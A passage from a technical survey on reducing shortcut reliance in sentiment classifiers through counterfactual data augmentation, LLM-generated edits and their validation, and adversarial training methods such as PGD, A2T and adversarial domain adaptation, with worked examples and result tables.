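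Training on the automatic edits lowered accuracy on the original test set of whole IMDb reviews from 81.6% to 74.2%. Wang and Culotta attribute the loss to the model relying less on shortcuts, which still work on that test. This can't be the full explanation, because training on human revisions also weakens the shortcuts but left accuracy at 81.8%. Some of the loss probably comes from poor edits, such as replacing "terrible" to produce a film that "consists of pleasant dialogue". When Wang and Culotta cut the augmented training set to the size of the original, the automatic method scored 71.3% on the revised reviews and only 64.8% on the originals. An LSTM trained with the full set of automatic edits gained just 3.7 points on the revised reviews and lost 12 on the originals.

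The shortcut weakened but did not disappear. The weight of "free" in the Kindle classifier went from −1.41 to −0.92, about a third of the way to zero.

### Filtering and infilling

The next methods used pretrained language models to write the replacements. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Efficacy of Automatically Generated Counterfactuals for Sentiment Analysis*, took sentiment words from a dictionary and ranked them by how much the classifier's output changed when each was masked. They then either deleted the highest-ranked words or had a language model propose replacements, accepting only words with the opposite sentiment. Editing a review took about 3.4 seconds.

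They kept an edited review only if its similarity to the original, measured by MoverScore, was above 0.55, the lowest score they found between a human revision and its original. They then trained BERT on 1,700 original reviews and 1,700 edits, using either edits that had passed the filter or edits that had failed it. With the edits that passed, accuracy was 90.6% on the original test set and 87.9% on Yelp reviews. With the edits that failed, it was 87.1% and 79.0%, compared with 87.4% and 84.3% for the original reviews alone. The two augmented sets were the same size, so the gap between them comes from the edits.

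The method has trouble with reviews that contain no obvious sentiment words. Yang and colleagues give the example of a reviewer who recommends watching a film only with a gun to your head. Deleting negations can also make a review's sentiment unclear. One reviewer wrote that some films "should not be remade", that this was one of them, and that it was "not a bad film". Deleting both negations produces a review in which the film should be remade and is bad, which is hard to label as positive or negative.

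If the classifier still predicted the old label after the sentiment words had changed, the program kept replacing other words until the prediction flipped. This extra step undermines the purpose of making counterfactual examples. In Yang and colleagues' example, the edited review praises an actress but the prediction stays negative, so the program replaces "her" with "their". If the classifier had wrongly linked "her" with negative reviews, keeping the word in this positive review would have done the most to correct the error.

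Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2022) dropped the sentiment dictionary in *AutoCAD*. They also worried that human editors repeat the same kinds of edits and so introduce new spurious patterns. Their program measures how strongly a trained classifier's output responds to small changes in each word's vector, and blanks out the words with the strongest effect. T5, a language model pretrained to fill gaps in text, then fills the blanks to match the opposite label.

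Left to itself, T5 may ignore the requested label and restore the original words. Wen and colleagues therefore trained it with two terms. Let $z$ be the removed words, $x-z$ the text with blanks, $y$ the original label and $\hat{y}$ any other label. The loss is

$$-\sum_t \log P(z_t \mid z_{<t},\, x-z,\, y) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{\hat{y} \neq y} \sum_t \log\big(1 - P(z_t \mid z_{<t},\, x-z,\, \hat{y})\big).$$

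The first term rewards T5 for producing the original words under the original label. The second penalises it for producing the same words under a different label, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of this penalty. On SNLI, a data set for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the second term raised the share of edits that changed the label from 42% to 69%.

For sentiment, Wen and colleagues trained four BERT and RoBERTa models on SST-2 and averaged their accuracy over IMDb, Yelp and two sets of human-edited IMDb reviews. Adding AutoCAD's edits to the training data raised this average by 2.7 to 4.6 points, while accuracy on SST-2 changed by at most about a point. Part of the gain may have come from more varied text. Translating reviews into another language and back, which keeps the label, raised the larger RoBERTa model's average by 2.7 points, compared with 3.9 for AutoCAD, but back-translation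 made the larger BERT model much worse.

AutoCAD's weak point is its final check, which keeps an edited text only if the classifier predicts the new label. The classifier was trained on the original data, so it may rely on the same shortcut that the edits are meant to correct. If it treats "free" as a strong sign of a negative review, AutoCAD discards edited reviews that praise a free book.

### Large language models as editors

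A prompt to a large language model can replace most of this machinery, but one request is often not enough. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) compared single requests with a loop that returns failed edits to the language model with feedback, such as the classifier's confidence or the words that influenced it most. On IMDb, single requests changed a BERT classifier's prediction in 58.5% to 92.4% of cases, depending on the language model and the prompt, while the loop did so in 96% to 100%. These figures count changed predictions, so they don't show how often the correct label changed.

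Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dually Self-Improved Counterfactual Data Augmentation Using Large Language Model*, used the classifier's reactions to train the editor. They started with the classifier they wanted to improve, selected the three phrases to which its last layer gave the most attention, and masked them one at a time. The language model Qwen2.5 proposed several ways to fill each gap. For an edited text $\hat{x}$ and a new label $\hat{y}$, each proposal received the score

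$$\delta = p(\hat{y} \mid \hat{x}) - p(\hat{y} \mid x),$$

the rise in the classifier's probability for the new label. If an edit raises the probability of "positive" from 0.05 to 0.90, its score is 0.85.

For each gap, Zhang and colleagues paired the highest-scoring proposal with a random one that scored below 0.7. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on these pairs by direct preference optimisation, which makes a language model more likely to produce the preferred text in each pair. They kept the fine-tuned model's new edits that scored above 0.7.

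Most of their experiments concern inference between sentences. In their one sentiment experiment, on SST-2, the edits raised a RoBERTa model's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) from 93.0 to 95.9. Edits from DISCO, an earlier method based on language models, raised it to 94.3. This is a good result for an already strong model. But the model was tested on the original test set, so the gain is little evidence that it relies less on shortcuts. And because the classifier scores the edits, it can again reject the ones that contradict its shortcut.

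### Checking the new labels

All these programs assign the new label before anyone knows whether the edit worked. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured how often such edits work. Five language models edited texts from three data sets (SST-2, news topics and sentence inference) using two prompting methods, and 15 models, some of them the same as the editors, judged the results by labelling them. For each combination of editor, method and data set, 45 edited texts were also each labelled by at least two of 90 native English speakers recruited for the study.

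On SST-2, the participants found that only 42% to 73% of the edits had reversed the sentiment. In nine of the ten combinations of editor and prompting method, every judge counted more reversals than the participants did. The gap was widest when Llama3-70B judged its own edits. It classified 85.6% of them as reversing the sentiment, compared with 42.2% for the participants.

The participants were an imperfect standard. They agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and a rate based on 45 texts has a margin of error of about 14 points. They also labelled every edited inference example as changed, and Wang, Nguyen and colleagues suspect that inserted keywords swayed them. But the gap on SST-2 is too large and consistent to dismiss.

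It helps to choose a judge from a different model family, mainly because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes. If it mistakes a half-finished edit for a complete reversal while writing, it will probably do so again while checking. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues counted how often each type of judge came closest to the participants' rate and how often it was furthest away. Independent judges that had not trained on the data set in question did best, coming closest 2.17 times as often as they were furthest away. For independent judges fine-tuned on the data set, the ratio was 0.54, although these were generally the most accurate classifiers.

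The advice to avoid fine-tuned judges is less well supported for sentiment, because two judges can produce the same rate while labelling individual texts differently. Mistral-Large, an independent judge without fine-tuning, came closest to the participants' rate in seven of the ten SST-2 combinations, but its average gap over all ten was 20 percentage points. Choosing labels by coin toss would give a rate of about 50% and an average gap of only 10 points.

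A judge's labels ultimately need to be good to train on. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues trained BERT on 500 SST-2 texts plus edited versions labelled by each judge. Without the edited versions, accuracy on the original test set was 77.9%. Adding them raised accuracy, averaged over the five editors, to 80.4% with Mistral-Large's labels and 84.6% with labels from either fine-tuned BERT or fine-tuned RoBERTa. An independent judge is still the sensible default, but its agreement with people should be measured text by text, on a sample that people have labelled.

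Other experiments also support validating the edits. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) deals with opinions about one aspect of a product or service, such as a restaurant's food. Accuracy on counterfactual pairs was 62.8% without augmentation, 68.7% with edits from a prompt alone, and 74.6% with validated edits. In *Macro* (2026), which covers classification in several languages, edits from one earlier method lowered accuracy on both data sets, by 0.8% and 2.2%.

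### What wrong labels do to the word counts

Suppose the training set again consists of negative reviews that call a free book boring and positive ones that call a new book interesting, but with 100 of each. A program edits all 200 and reverses every label. In 10% of cases, it makes an edit that doesn't change the opinion, such as replacing "sounded" with "seemed". As a result, ten texts that call a free book boring are labeled positive, and ten that call a new book interesting are labeled negative.

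| What happens to the 20 failed edits | "free": negative / positive | "boring": negative / positive |
|---|---|---|
| No edits fail | 100 / 100 | 200 / 0 |
| They stay, with the wrong label | 100 / 100 | 190 / 10 |
| They stay, with the corrected label | 110 / 90 | 200 / 0 |
| The researcher removes them | 100 / 90 | 190 / 0 |
| The researcher removes them and their originals | 90 / 90 | 180 / 0 |

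The wrong labels leave "free" balanced, because every text that contains it still has a partner with the opposite label. They do affect "boring", which is now negative 19 times out of 20. A naive Bayes classifier, which derives each word's weight from such counts, would still treat it as strongly negative. If a share $e$ of the edits fails, the ratio of negative to positive texts with "boring" is $(2-e):e$. This ratio is 19 to 1 when 10% of the edits fail, but only 4 to 1 at 40%, which is within the range that the participants found on SST-2.

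A classifier that fits all its weights together can also learn a new shortcut. Of the texts that contain "boring", 110 mention a free book and 90 mention a new one. The ten with a positive label all mention a free book, so the classifier can reduce its error by treating "free" as slightly positive, the reverse of the original fault.

Correcting or removing the failed edits fixes the problem with "boring" but makes "free" lean negative again. Removing the whole pair is the only one of these fixes that avoids both problems, though it loses some data. A filter should therefore discard the original along with the failed edit, or send the original back to be edited again.

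### Mixing edited and unedited text

The edits balance a word only if they make up enough of the training set. Suppose "free" occurs in a tenth of all reviews, and 60% of those are negative. In 1,700 original reviews, it then appears in 102 negative and 68 positive ones, and adding an edited partner for each review brings both counts to 170. If the same 1,700 edits are added to 19,000 originals instead, the totals are 1,208 negative and 862 positive, so 58% of the reviews containing "free" are still negative.

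Kaushik and colleagues trained models on their human-revised reviews mixed with either an equal number of original reviews or 19,000 originals. On revised reviews, a linear bag-of-words classifier scored 87.3% with the equal mixture and 76.2% with the 19,000 originals, while BERT's score fell by only about a point.

Giving the edited texts less weight in the loss has a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the loss on edited texts by a factor $\lambda$, so that at $\lambda = 0.5$ two edited texts count as much as one original. On SNLI, the best $\lambda$ was 0.4 with edits from the smaller Qwen2.5 model and 0.6 with edits from the larger one. With the larger model's edits, the F1 score was 64.9 at $\lambda = 0.6$ and 60.9 at full weight, compared with 58.3 without edits.

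A lower weight limits the damage from bad edits, which may be why the larger model's edits could be given a higher weight. But a lower weight also leaves the data less balanced. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the 100 positive texts with "free" in the earlier example count as 50, against 100 negative ones. Zhang and colleagues compared the settings on the original test set, and a higher weight might be better for a model that has to handle revised reviews.

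The remaining choice is whether a review and its edited version belong in the same batch, the group of texts from which the model computes one update. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PairCFR*, put them together, partly to correct a side effect of training on pairs. They describe a small model in which the probability of a positive label is $f = \sigma(w_r x_r + w_c x_c)$. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $x_r$ stands for the edited words and $x_c$ for the words that stay the same. If the original is positive and the edit changes $x_r$ to $c_r$, the gradients of the loss on the pair are

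$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_c} = \big[f(\text{edited}) - (1 - f(\text{original}))\big]\, x_c,$$

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_r} = f(\text{edited})\, c_r - (1 - f(\text{original}))\, x_r.$$

With both weights at zero, $f$ is ½ for both texts, so the first gradient is zero. This is why the unedited words gained no weight in the example with eight reviews. If $x_r$ is 1 for "interesting" and $c_r$ is −1 for "boring", the second gradient is −1, and training increases the weight of the edited words.

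The researcher wants the model to ignore "free", but the training also teaches it to ignore every other word that the editor left alone. In the Atlantis review, "fantastic" appears under both labels, so that pair teaches the model to rely on "supposed" and ignore "fantastic". Qiu and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may also misclassify sentences like "This movie is not that good", where the meaning depends on how several words combine.

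Their remedy is to add a contrastive loss, which makes the model's internal vectors similar for texts with the same label and dissimilar for texts with different labels. It compares each review with its edited partner, which differs only in the edited words, and with unrelated reviews of the opposite label, which differ in many other words too. The first comparison requires both members of the pair to be in the same batch. With the ordinary loss alone, splitting the pair matters less, because the opposing updates to the shared words still largely cancel over a full pass through the data. The edited partner dominates the contrastive comparisons in a small batch, but the unrelated reviews can outweigh it in a large one.

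## Training against adversarial changes that keep the label

Adversarial training in the strict sense uses changes that keep the label, unlike the label-reversing edits used in counterfactual augmentation. Training on word substitutions has made sentiment models harder to fool with other word substitutions, mostly without hurting accuracy on ordinary reviews. Whether this training also weakens a shortcut depends on which changes the researcher allows.

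### The objective

The objective is to minimise the average loss after making the allowed change to each text that increases its loss most. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) study the same objective for images in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* and write $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of allowed changes.

Mądry and colleagues present a very low loss on this objective as a guarantee that the model resists every change in $\mathcal{S}$, including changes nobody has tried. But the guarantee covers only $\mathcal{S}$, and with a neural network it is hard to be sure the search has found the worst change. The fast gradient sign method approximates this search by using the gradient to find how the loss responds to each input number, then moving every number by the same amount in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) also follows the gradient,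 but it takes several smaller steps and moves back to an allowed point whenever a step leaves $\mathcal{S}$.

### Shifting word vectors

A word can't change by a small amount, but the vector that represents it inside a model can. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, used this to bring adversarial training to text. Their classifier was an LSTM that had first learned to predict the next word. One training step works like this:

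1. Run a labelled review through the model and compute $g$, the gradient of the loss with respect to all the word vectors in the review.
2. Shift the vectors by $r = \epsilon\, g / \lVert g \rVert_2$, a step of length $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If the gradient were (3, 4), which has length 5, and $\epsilon$ were 0.5, the shift would be (0.3, 0.4).
3. Compute the loss on the shifted vectors with the original label, add it to the ordinary loss, and update the weights to reduce the sum.

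The limit $\epsilon$ applies to the review as a whole, so the words that affect the loss most get most of the shift. Training could make the word vectors so long that a shift of length $\epsilon$ hardly matters. Miyato and colleagues prevent this by rescaling the vectors to a fixed mean and variance.

Adversarial training cut the error rate on the original IMDb test set from 7.39% to 6.21%, about 295 fewer mistakes in 25,000 reviews. Replacing the adversarial shift with random noise gave an error rate of 7.20%, so most of the gain came from choosing the direction of the shift. Adversarial training also cut the error rate on Amazon electronics reviews from 6.24% to 5.61%, and on short extracts from Rotten Tomatoes film reviews from 17.9% to 16.8%. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) re-implemented the method and reported an error rate of 6.12%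 on IMDb, and 6.08% for its own variant.

A version called virtual adversarial training needs no labels, because it penalises any difference between the model's predictions before and after the shift. With 50,000 unlabelled reviews added, it reached an error rate of 5.91% on IMDb, but on Rotten Tomatoes it raised the error rate to 19.1%. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the loss on the unlabelled texts overwhelmed the loss on the few short labelled ones.

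Miyato and colleagues offered adversarial training as a way to reduce overfitting rather than as a defence, since a shifted word vector doesn't correspond to any word that an attacker could type. They also found that "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good" in the ordinary model, presumably because the two words occur in the same places in a sentence, but the nineteenth after adversarial training. This suggests that the model separates genuine sentiment words better, but they did not test whether it relied less on names or genres.

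### Replacing words with synonyms

Word substitution produces texts that an attacker could actually write. Yoo and Qi's method, A2T, makes the search cheap enough to repeat during training:

1. Train the model on the unedited texts for one pass.
2. Take a training text, compute the gradient of the loss, and rank the words by the size of the gradient at each word's vector.
3. Working down the ranking, replace words with their nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors that has been adjusted to bring synonyms together. Accept a replacement only if it is the same part of speech and a small language model, DistilBERT, rates the new text as similar to the old one.
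4. Keep the texts that fool the model, with their original labels, until there are enough to equal 20% of the training set.
5. Train on the original and adversarial texts together for one pass, then attack the updated model again. Yoo and Qi made three such passes.

A2T ranks the words in a review by gradient, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the model. TextFooler, an older attack, ranks them by deleting each word in turn and measuring how the model's output changes, which can take hundreds of passes for a long review. Attacking 1,000 IMDb reviews took about 100 minutes with A2T and almost five hours with TextFooler.

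The next table shows what percentage of attacks on IMDb reviews succeeded. A2T-MLM is a variant that gets its replacements from a masked language model. The last four rows are attacks from earlier work.

| Attack | BERT, ordinary training | BERT, A2T training | RoBERTa, ordinary training | RoBERTa, A2T training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9 | 12.7 | 34.3 | 12.4 |
| A2T-MLM | 76.6 | 61.7 | 81.5 | 69.8 |
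| PSO | 43.8 | 16.5 | 34.8 | 12.9 |
| BAE | 60.5 | 46.7 | 65.5 | 56.8 |
| PWWS | 87.5 | 70.9 | 96.6 | 84.4 |
| TextFooler | 85.0 | 66.0 | 95.2 | 82.4 |

The defence also worked against every other attack, though usually much less well, and its effect varied between data sets. TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell only from 91.6% to 90.6% on Rotten Tomatoes, and it rose from 55.9% to 57.9% on Yelp.

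Adding training data without attacking the model produces some of the gain. Training BERT with a similar number of back-translated reviews, not chosen for difficulty, lowered the A2T attack's success rate on IMDb from 42.9% to 33.1%. A2T training lowered it far more.

Testing a defence on a fixed set of adversarial examples can make it look much better than it is. Yoo and Qi collected 1,000 TextFooler examples that had fooled the ordinary BERT model on IMDb, and the A2T-trained model labelled 94.0% of them correctly. But a fresh TextFooler attack on the A2T-trained model succeeded 66.0% of the time, because it searched for that model's remaining weaknesses instead of reusing examples that exploited the ordinary model's.

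Accuracy on unedited text rose slightly, from 93.97% to 94.49% for BERT on IMDb and from 95.26% to 95.57% for RoBERTa, and by similar amounts on Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp. Accuracy on reviews from a different source than the training data rose in four of six comparisons, mostly by less than a percentage point. The largest change was a drop from 90.60% to 88.45% for BERT trained on Rotten Tomatoes and tested on Yelp.

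Training with A2T-MLM lowered clean accuracy in all six sentiment comparisons. Yoo and Qi attribute this to the masked language model, which proposes words that fit the context whether or not they preserve the meaning. "Bad" fits almost anywhere "good" does, and if the program makes that replacement but keeps the label, the model is trained on a wrong answer. The reverse error occurs in counterfactual training when an edited review gets a new label but still expresses the same opinion.

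### What the allowed changes do to a shortcut

A linear model shows why resistance to attacks and freedom from shortcuts are different things. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1 and the model's score be $w \cdot x + b$. The margin, $y(w \cdot x + b)$, is positive when the prediction is correct, and a larger margin means a lower loss. Now allow each input number to move by at most $e$. The worst change moves every number against the correct label, which lowers the margin by $e$ times the sum of the absolute weights. Training on the worst case then means minimising

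$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\big(1 + \exp\big(e \lVert w \rVert_1 - y(w \cdot x + b)\big)\big)\Big], \qquad \lVert w \rVert_1 = \sum_i |w_i|.$$

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived this result and compared it with L1 regularisation, which adds the same sum as a fixed penalty after the loss is calculated. Adversarial training includes the sum in the loss calculation itself, so it matters less once the model classifies a text with a wide margin. Both methods penalise a unit of weight on "boring" as much as a unit on an actor's name.

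Suppose each review has two features. The first is +1 if the review says "interesting" and −1 if it says "boring". The second is +1 if it names Morgan Freeman and −1 if it names Adam Sandler. Freeman appears only in positive reviews and Sandler only in negative ones, much like the names Eshuijs and colleagues planted. The margin on every training review is then $w_1 + w_2$. The table gives the margins for three ways of dividing a total weight of 2, before and after the worst allowed change.

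| Weight on the opinion word | Weight on the name | No change | Each number moves by up to 0.5 | The pair moves a total distance of up to 0.5 | Someone may swap the names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.29 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

The three models are equally good both without any change and when each number can move by 0.5, so training on that worst case does not favor the opinion word. With $e = 1$, all three margins would be zero, leaving nothing to learn from. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) similarly finds that a large $e$ can make this kind of training fail altogether.

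A limit on the total distance makes the shortcut problem worse. The worst change now lowers the margin by 0.5 times $\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2}$, which is smallest when the model divides its weight equally between the opinion word and the name. An attacker who has to disturb both can do less damage to each, so the shortcut becomes useful as a backup. Miyato and colleagues placed this type of limit on their shifts.

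Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found the same effect in a linear regression model. When the limit on changes applied to each number separately, reliance on spurious features grew only if those features had a larger scale than the genuine ones. The same would happen in the example if the name feature were ±2. Each unit of weight would then add 2 to the margin for the name and 1 for the opinion word. After the worst change of 0.5 to each number, these contributions would fall to 1.5 and 0.5, so the name would contribute three times as much as the opinion word instead of twice as much. Moayeri and colleagues also tested twenty adversarially trained image classifiers, which relied more on backgrounds than ordinary classifiers did.

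*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) shows that the effect can also go the other way. In simple synthetic data, training with a separate limit on the change to each number can reduce reliance on a spurious feature if that feature's correlation with the label is only moderate. When the correlation was very strong, this happened only if the genuine feature was easier to learn. Neither result can safely be carried over to BERT, where nobody knows in advance which features are large or easy to learn. But together they show that a model that resists small changes can still rely on shortcuts.

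The last column of the table differs because the attacker can change the shortcut itself by swapping Freeman and Sandler. The worst-case margin is then $w_1 - |w_2|$ on every review, so any weight on the name raises the loss and the best value of $w_2$ is zero. That result fits Eisenstein's criterion that a film review's sentiment should not depend on who the actors are. However, a program that swaps names would have to skip sentences such as "he is no Morgan Freeman", where the swap changes the meaning.

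A2T never makes such a swap, because names have no synonyms and a synonym for "free" still means that the book cost nothing. To use adversarial training against a shortcut, the researcher has to suspect a particular feature, such as names, prices or genres, and add the swaps to $\mathcal{S}$. Counterfactual augmentation doesn't require the researcher to know which feature to target.

Yoo and Qi used LIME to estimate how important each word was to their models' predictions, then deleted up to ten of the most important words. The average loss of confidence, expressed as a score, was 7.78 for the ordinary BERT model on IMDb and 10.74 after A2T training. Yoo and Qi take this to mean that LIME's explanations describe the retrained model more faithfully. The higher score doesn't show that the model relied on the right words, since deleting an actor's name from a review would also lower the confidence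 of a model that relied on the name.

### Newer models and unfamiliar attacks

Training on shifted word vectors looks like a weaker defence against word attacks than it once did. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) fine-tuned three pretrained encoders on SST-2, with and without five-iteration PGD, and attacked the entire test set. The table shows percentage accuracy.

| Model | Training | Unedited text | Under TextFooler | Under TextBugger |
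|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 91.5 | 6.6 | 28.1 |
| BERT | PGD | 92.6 | 8.7 | 34.3 |
| RoBERTa | Ordinary | 93.8 | 7.8 | 31.5 |
| RoBERTa | PGD | 94.3 | 8.8 | 34.2 |
| DeBERTa | Ordinary | 95.2 | 8.6 | 39.7 |
| DeBERTa | PGD | 94.7 | 8.7 | 38.9 |

TextFooler still fools every model almost every time. PGD did not help DeBERTa, the strongest of the three models on unedited text. Wang and Lin note that researchers often attribute such weak results to PGD's shifts, which may not resemble any change that real words can produce. Wang and Lin got better results by training models to be less confident, using a method from Raina and colleagues.

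Model size may help more on this task. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, fine-tuned generative models from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families as classifiers, then attacked them by adding ten tokens (words or fragments of words), chosen using the gradient, to the end of each text. Among Pythia models without adversarial training, the attack on IMDb succeeded almost every time against one with 7.6 million parameters, but less than 20% of the time against the largest, which has about 12 billion. Larger Qwen2.5 models were also somewhat more robust on IMDb. In both families, however, larger models were not reliably more robust on spam detection, so the trend may not hold outside sentiment.

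When Howe and colleagues added adversarial training, larger models needed fewer adversarial examples than smaller ones to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more computation. The larger models were also often better at resisting a kind of attack that the training had not included. The detailed results are for tasks such as identifying spam and harmful text, and it isn't clear how much room for improvement there would be on film reviews.

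Results for smaller models on related tasks are mixed. Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, trained BERT on hate speech, then political bias, then gender bias, with and without 10% adversarial examples in the data. After all three tasks, the adversarial examples had raised accuracy under A2T attack from 45.2% to 48.9% on political bias and from 47.3% to 50.3% on gender bias, but lowered it from 55.0% to 52.5% on hate speech, the first task.

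How far a defence carries over seems to depend on how similar the new attacks look to those in training. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) reports on a model that chooses among listed options, which attackers can mislead by inserting a sentence that names one of them. For inserted sentences in the training data, fine-tuning on four families of attacks reduced the success rate from 20.0% to 0.4%. For inserted sentences from families left out of training, the rate fell from 33.4% to 3.4%. But for attacks that used unusual Unicode characters or flooded the text, it fell only from 25.4% to 20.2%. The model had learned to ignore a certain form of sentence, whatever its wording.

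*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found a similar limit in models that rank search results or score answers. Training on word swaps consistently helped against other swaps, but its effect against inserted text was weak or mixed, and sometimes harmful. A sentiment model trained with A2T should therefore resist new synonym attacks better than it resists an extra sentence at the end of a review. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) did find that sentiment models resist added phrases better after fine-tuning on them, but the retrained model still misclassified some negative reviews.

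### Gumbel noise against entity bias

Synonym-based training leaves out names, a gap that Tian, Chen and colleagues (2023) address in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Pre-trained Sentiment Classification via Adaptive Gumbel Attack*. They observe that a pretrained model's vector for a neutral entity such as "Apple" absorbs sentiment from the surrounding sentences, so a classifier can use the name as a shortcut. Because replacing the name would often change what the sentence is about, they change the model's internal representation of the text instead.

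Their method, Gater, adds pairs of small networks during training. Both networks in a pair receive a representation of the text in which the context of the entities is masked. The base network learns to preserve the representation as it is, with any bias it contains. The attack network learns to match a version with Gumbel noise, random numbers from a skewed distribution that Tian and colleagues expect to leave the meaning intact. The difference between the two outputs stands in for the sentiment bias, and the method applies it to the classifier's own representation:

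$$V_{\text{attacked}} = V_{\text{classifier}} - V_{\text{base}} + V_{\text{attack}}.$$

The classifier trains on both the attacked and the original representation. Gater adds further pairs, up to seven, while the classifier's average confidence stays at or below a set threshold. Only the classifier remains at test time. This is adversarial training only in a loose sense, because the "attack" doesn't search for the noise that raises the classifier's loss the most.

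To measure bias, Tian and colleagues took 400 entities from each of seven data sets, appended each entity ten times to various reviews, and recorded how far the predicted sentiment moved. With Gater, the bias scores were closer to zero for BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA. This is more direct evidence about a shortcut than any attack success rate. Still, a review that ends with the same name ten times is unusual, and the test doesn't show whether Gater helps the models classify more reviews correctly when the name is associated with the wrong label.

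Across 28 combinations of model and data set, accuracy on the original test sets rose in 20 and stayed the same in eight. The largest gain was 2.0 points, for BERT on SemEval reviews, where the task is to judge opinions about particular aspects. On SST-2, BERT went from 94.9% to 95.2%, which is about five more correct answers out of 1,800. If names mislead these models, they rarely seem to cause errors on ordinary reviews.

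### People as the attackers

A program can search only the changes that its author has thought of. In model-in-the-loop collection, people instead write texts, see how a current model classifies them, and keep trying until it makes a mistake. Potts and colleagues (2021) collected part of DynaSent this way and took the rest from naturally occurring sentences. The dataset has 121,634 English sentences labelled positive, negative or neutral. Five crowdworkers checked each sentence, and the test sentences were selected so that the best models of the time would perform at chance.

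Training on such sentences is adversarial only in the loose sense, and they don't have to preserve the label of an earlier text. A writer who notices that "free" makes the model predict "negative" can write many positive sentences about free things, which weaken the link between the word and the negative label in the training data. If many writers do this, "free" may become associated with the positive label instead. Potts and colleagues recommend training a new model from scratch in each round rather than repeatedly fine-tuning the old one. A model fine-tuned only on the latest sentences could adapt to what fooled the previous model and get worse at ordinary reviews.

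### An opponent that guesses the topic

Adversarial domain adaptation leaves the text alone. Its opponent is a second classifier, the discriminator, which tries to tell from the model's internal representation which domain a text belongs to, for example books or music. The model has to predict the sentiment while making the discriminator's job difficult. With $G_f$ for the part that produces the representation, $G_y$ for the part that predicts the sentiment and $G_d$ for the discriminator, the two sides minimise

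$$\min_{G_f,\, G_y} \; L_y - \lambda L_d \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_{G_d} \; L_d.$$

$L_y$ is the error in predicting the sentiment, $L_d$ is the discriminator's error, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight training gives to confusing the discriminator. If the representation no longer reveals the topic, the model can't use the topic as a shortcut. This method requires topic labels, but the researcher doesn't need to know which topic words act as shortcuts.

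Lepekhin, Sharoff and Makarov (2026), in *Adversarial Training and Contrastive Loss*, tested the method on Amazon reviews from 24 product categories, each with 6,000 training and 2,000 test reviews. A multilingual BERT model could identify the category with a macro F1 score of 59%, so it had access to topic information. For each category, they drew 75% of the training reviews from that category and 25% from another on which the model did badly, then tested on under-represented categories.

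The task was to predict ratings from one to five stars. Lepekhin and colleagues scored it with quadratic weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and mistaking five stars for one counts sixteen times as much as mistaking five for four. Adversarial domain adaptation improved the score in 15 of the 24 categories. If each category were equally likely to improve or worsen, 15 or more would improve about 15% of the time, so this count alone is weak evidence. A contrastive loss that draws together the representations of reviews with similar ratings from different categories improved the score in 19. Under the same assumption, 19 or more would improve about 0.3% of the time. The two methods together did better than either alone.

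The best $\lambda$ for this task was small, about 0.05, and higher values made the predictions worse. One likely reason is that some words signal both topic and opinion. "Delicious" shows both that a review is about food and that the reviewer liked it, so training with a high $\lambda$ to remove topic information may remove information about opinion too.

For the Books category, Lepekhin and colleagues varied the main category's share of the training data and trained with ten random seeds. The improvement over ordinary BERT was statistically significant when that share was 67%, 70% or 80%, but not when it was 90% or more. They suggest that at such high shares the discriminator learns to give the same answer almost every time, since that is right for at least nine reviews in ten, and so has little effect on what the model learns. When the training data had no variation in topic, the method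 did about as well as ordinary BERT or slightly worse.

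## Results on revised reviews and on the original test set

Kaushik and colleagues tested five models on the 488 original test reviews and on the same reviews after crowdworkers had reversed their sentiment. Two are bag-of-words classifiers, a support vector machine (SVM) and naive Bayes. The Bi-LSTM reads each review in both directions and learns its word vectors from scratch, while the ELMo model gives an LSTM word vectors from a pretrained network. The fifth is BERT. The scores are low by current standards but remain the usual reference point.

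Each column below corresponds to a set of training reviews. Each cell gives percentage accuracy on the original test set, then on the revised test set.

| Model | 1,700 original | 1,700 revised | 3,400 original | 1,700 original and 1,700 revised | 19,000 original | 19,000 original and 1,700 revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 80.0 / 51.0 | 58.3 / 91.2 | 85.1 / 54.3 | 83.7 / 87.3 | 87.8 / 60.9 | 87.8 / 76.2 |
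| Naive Bayes | 74.9 / 47.3 | 50.9 / 88.7 | 82.4 / 48.2 | 86.1 / 91.2 | 84.3 / 42.8 | 85.2 / 48.4 |
| ELMo | 81.9 / 66.7 | 63.8 / 82.0 | 82.4 / 61.1 | 85.0 / 92.0 | 86.5 / 64.3 | 88.3 / 84.6 |
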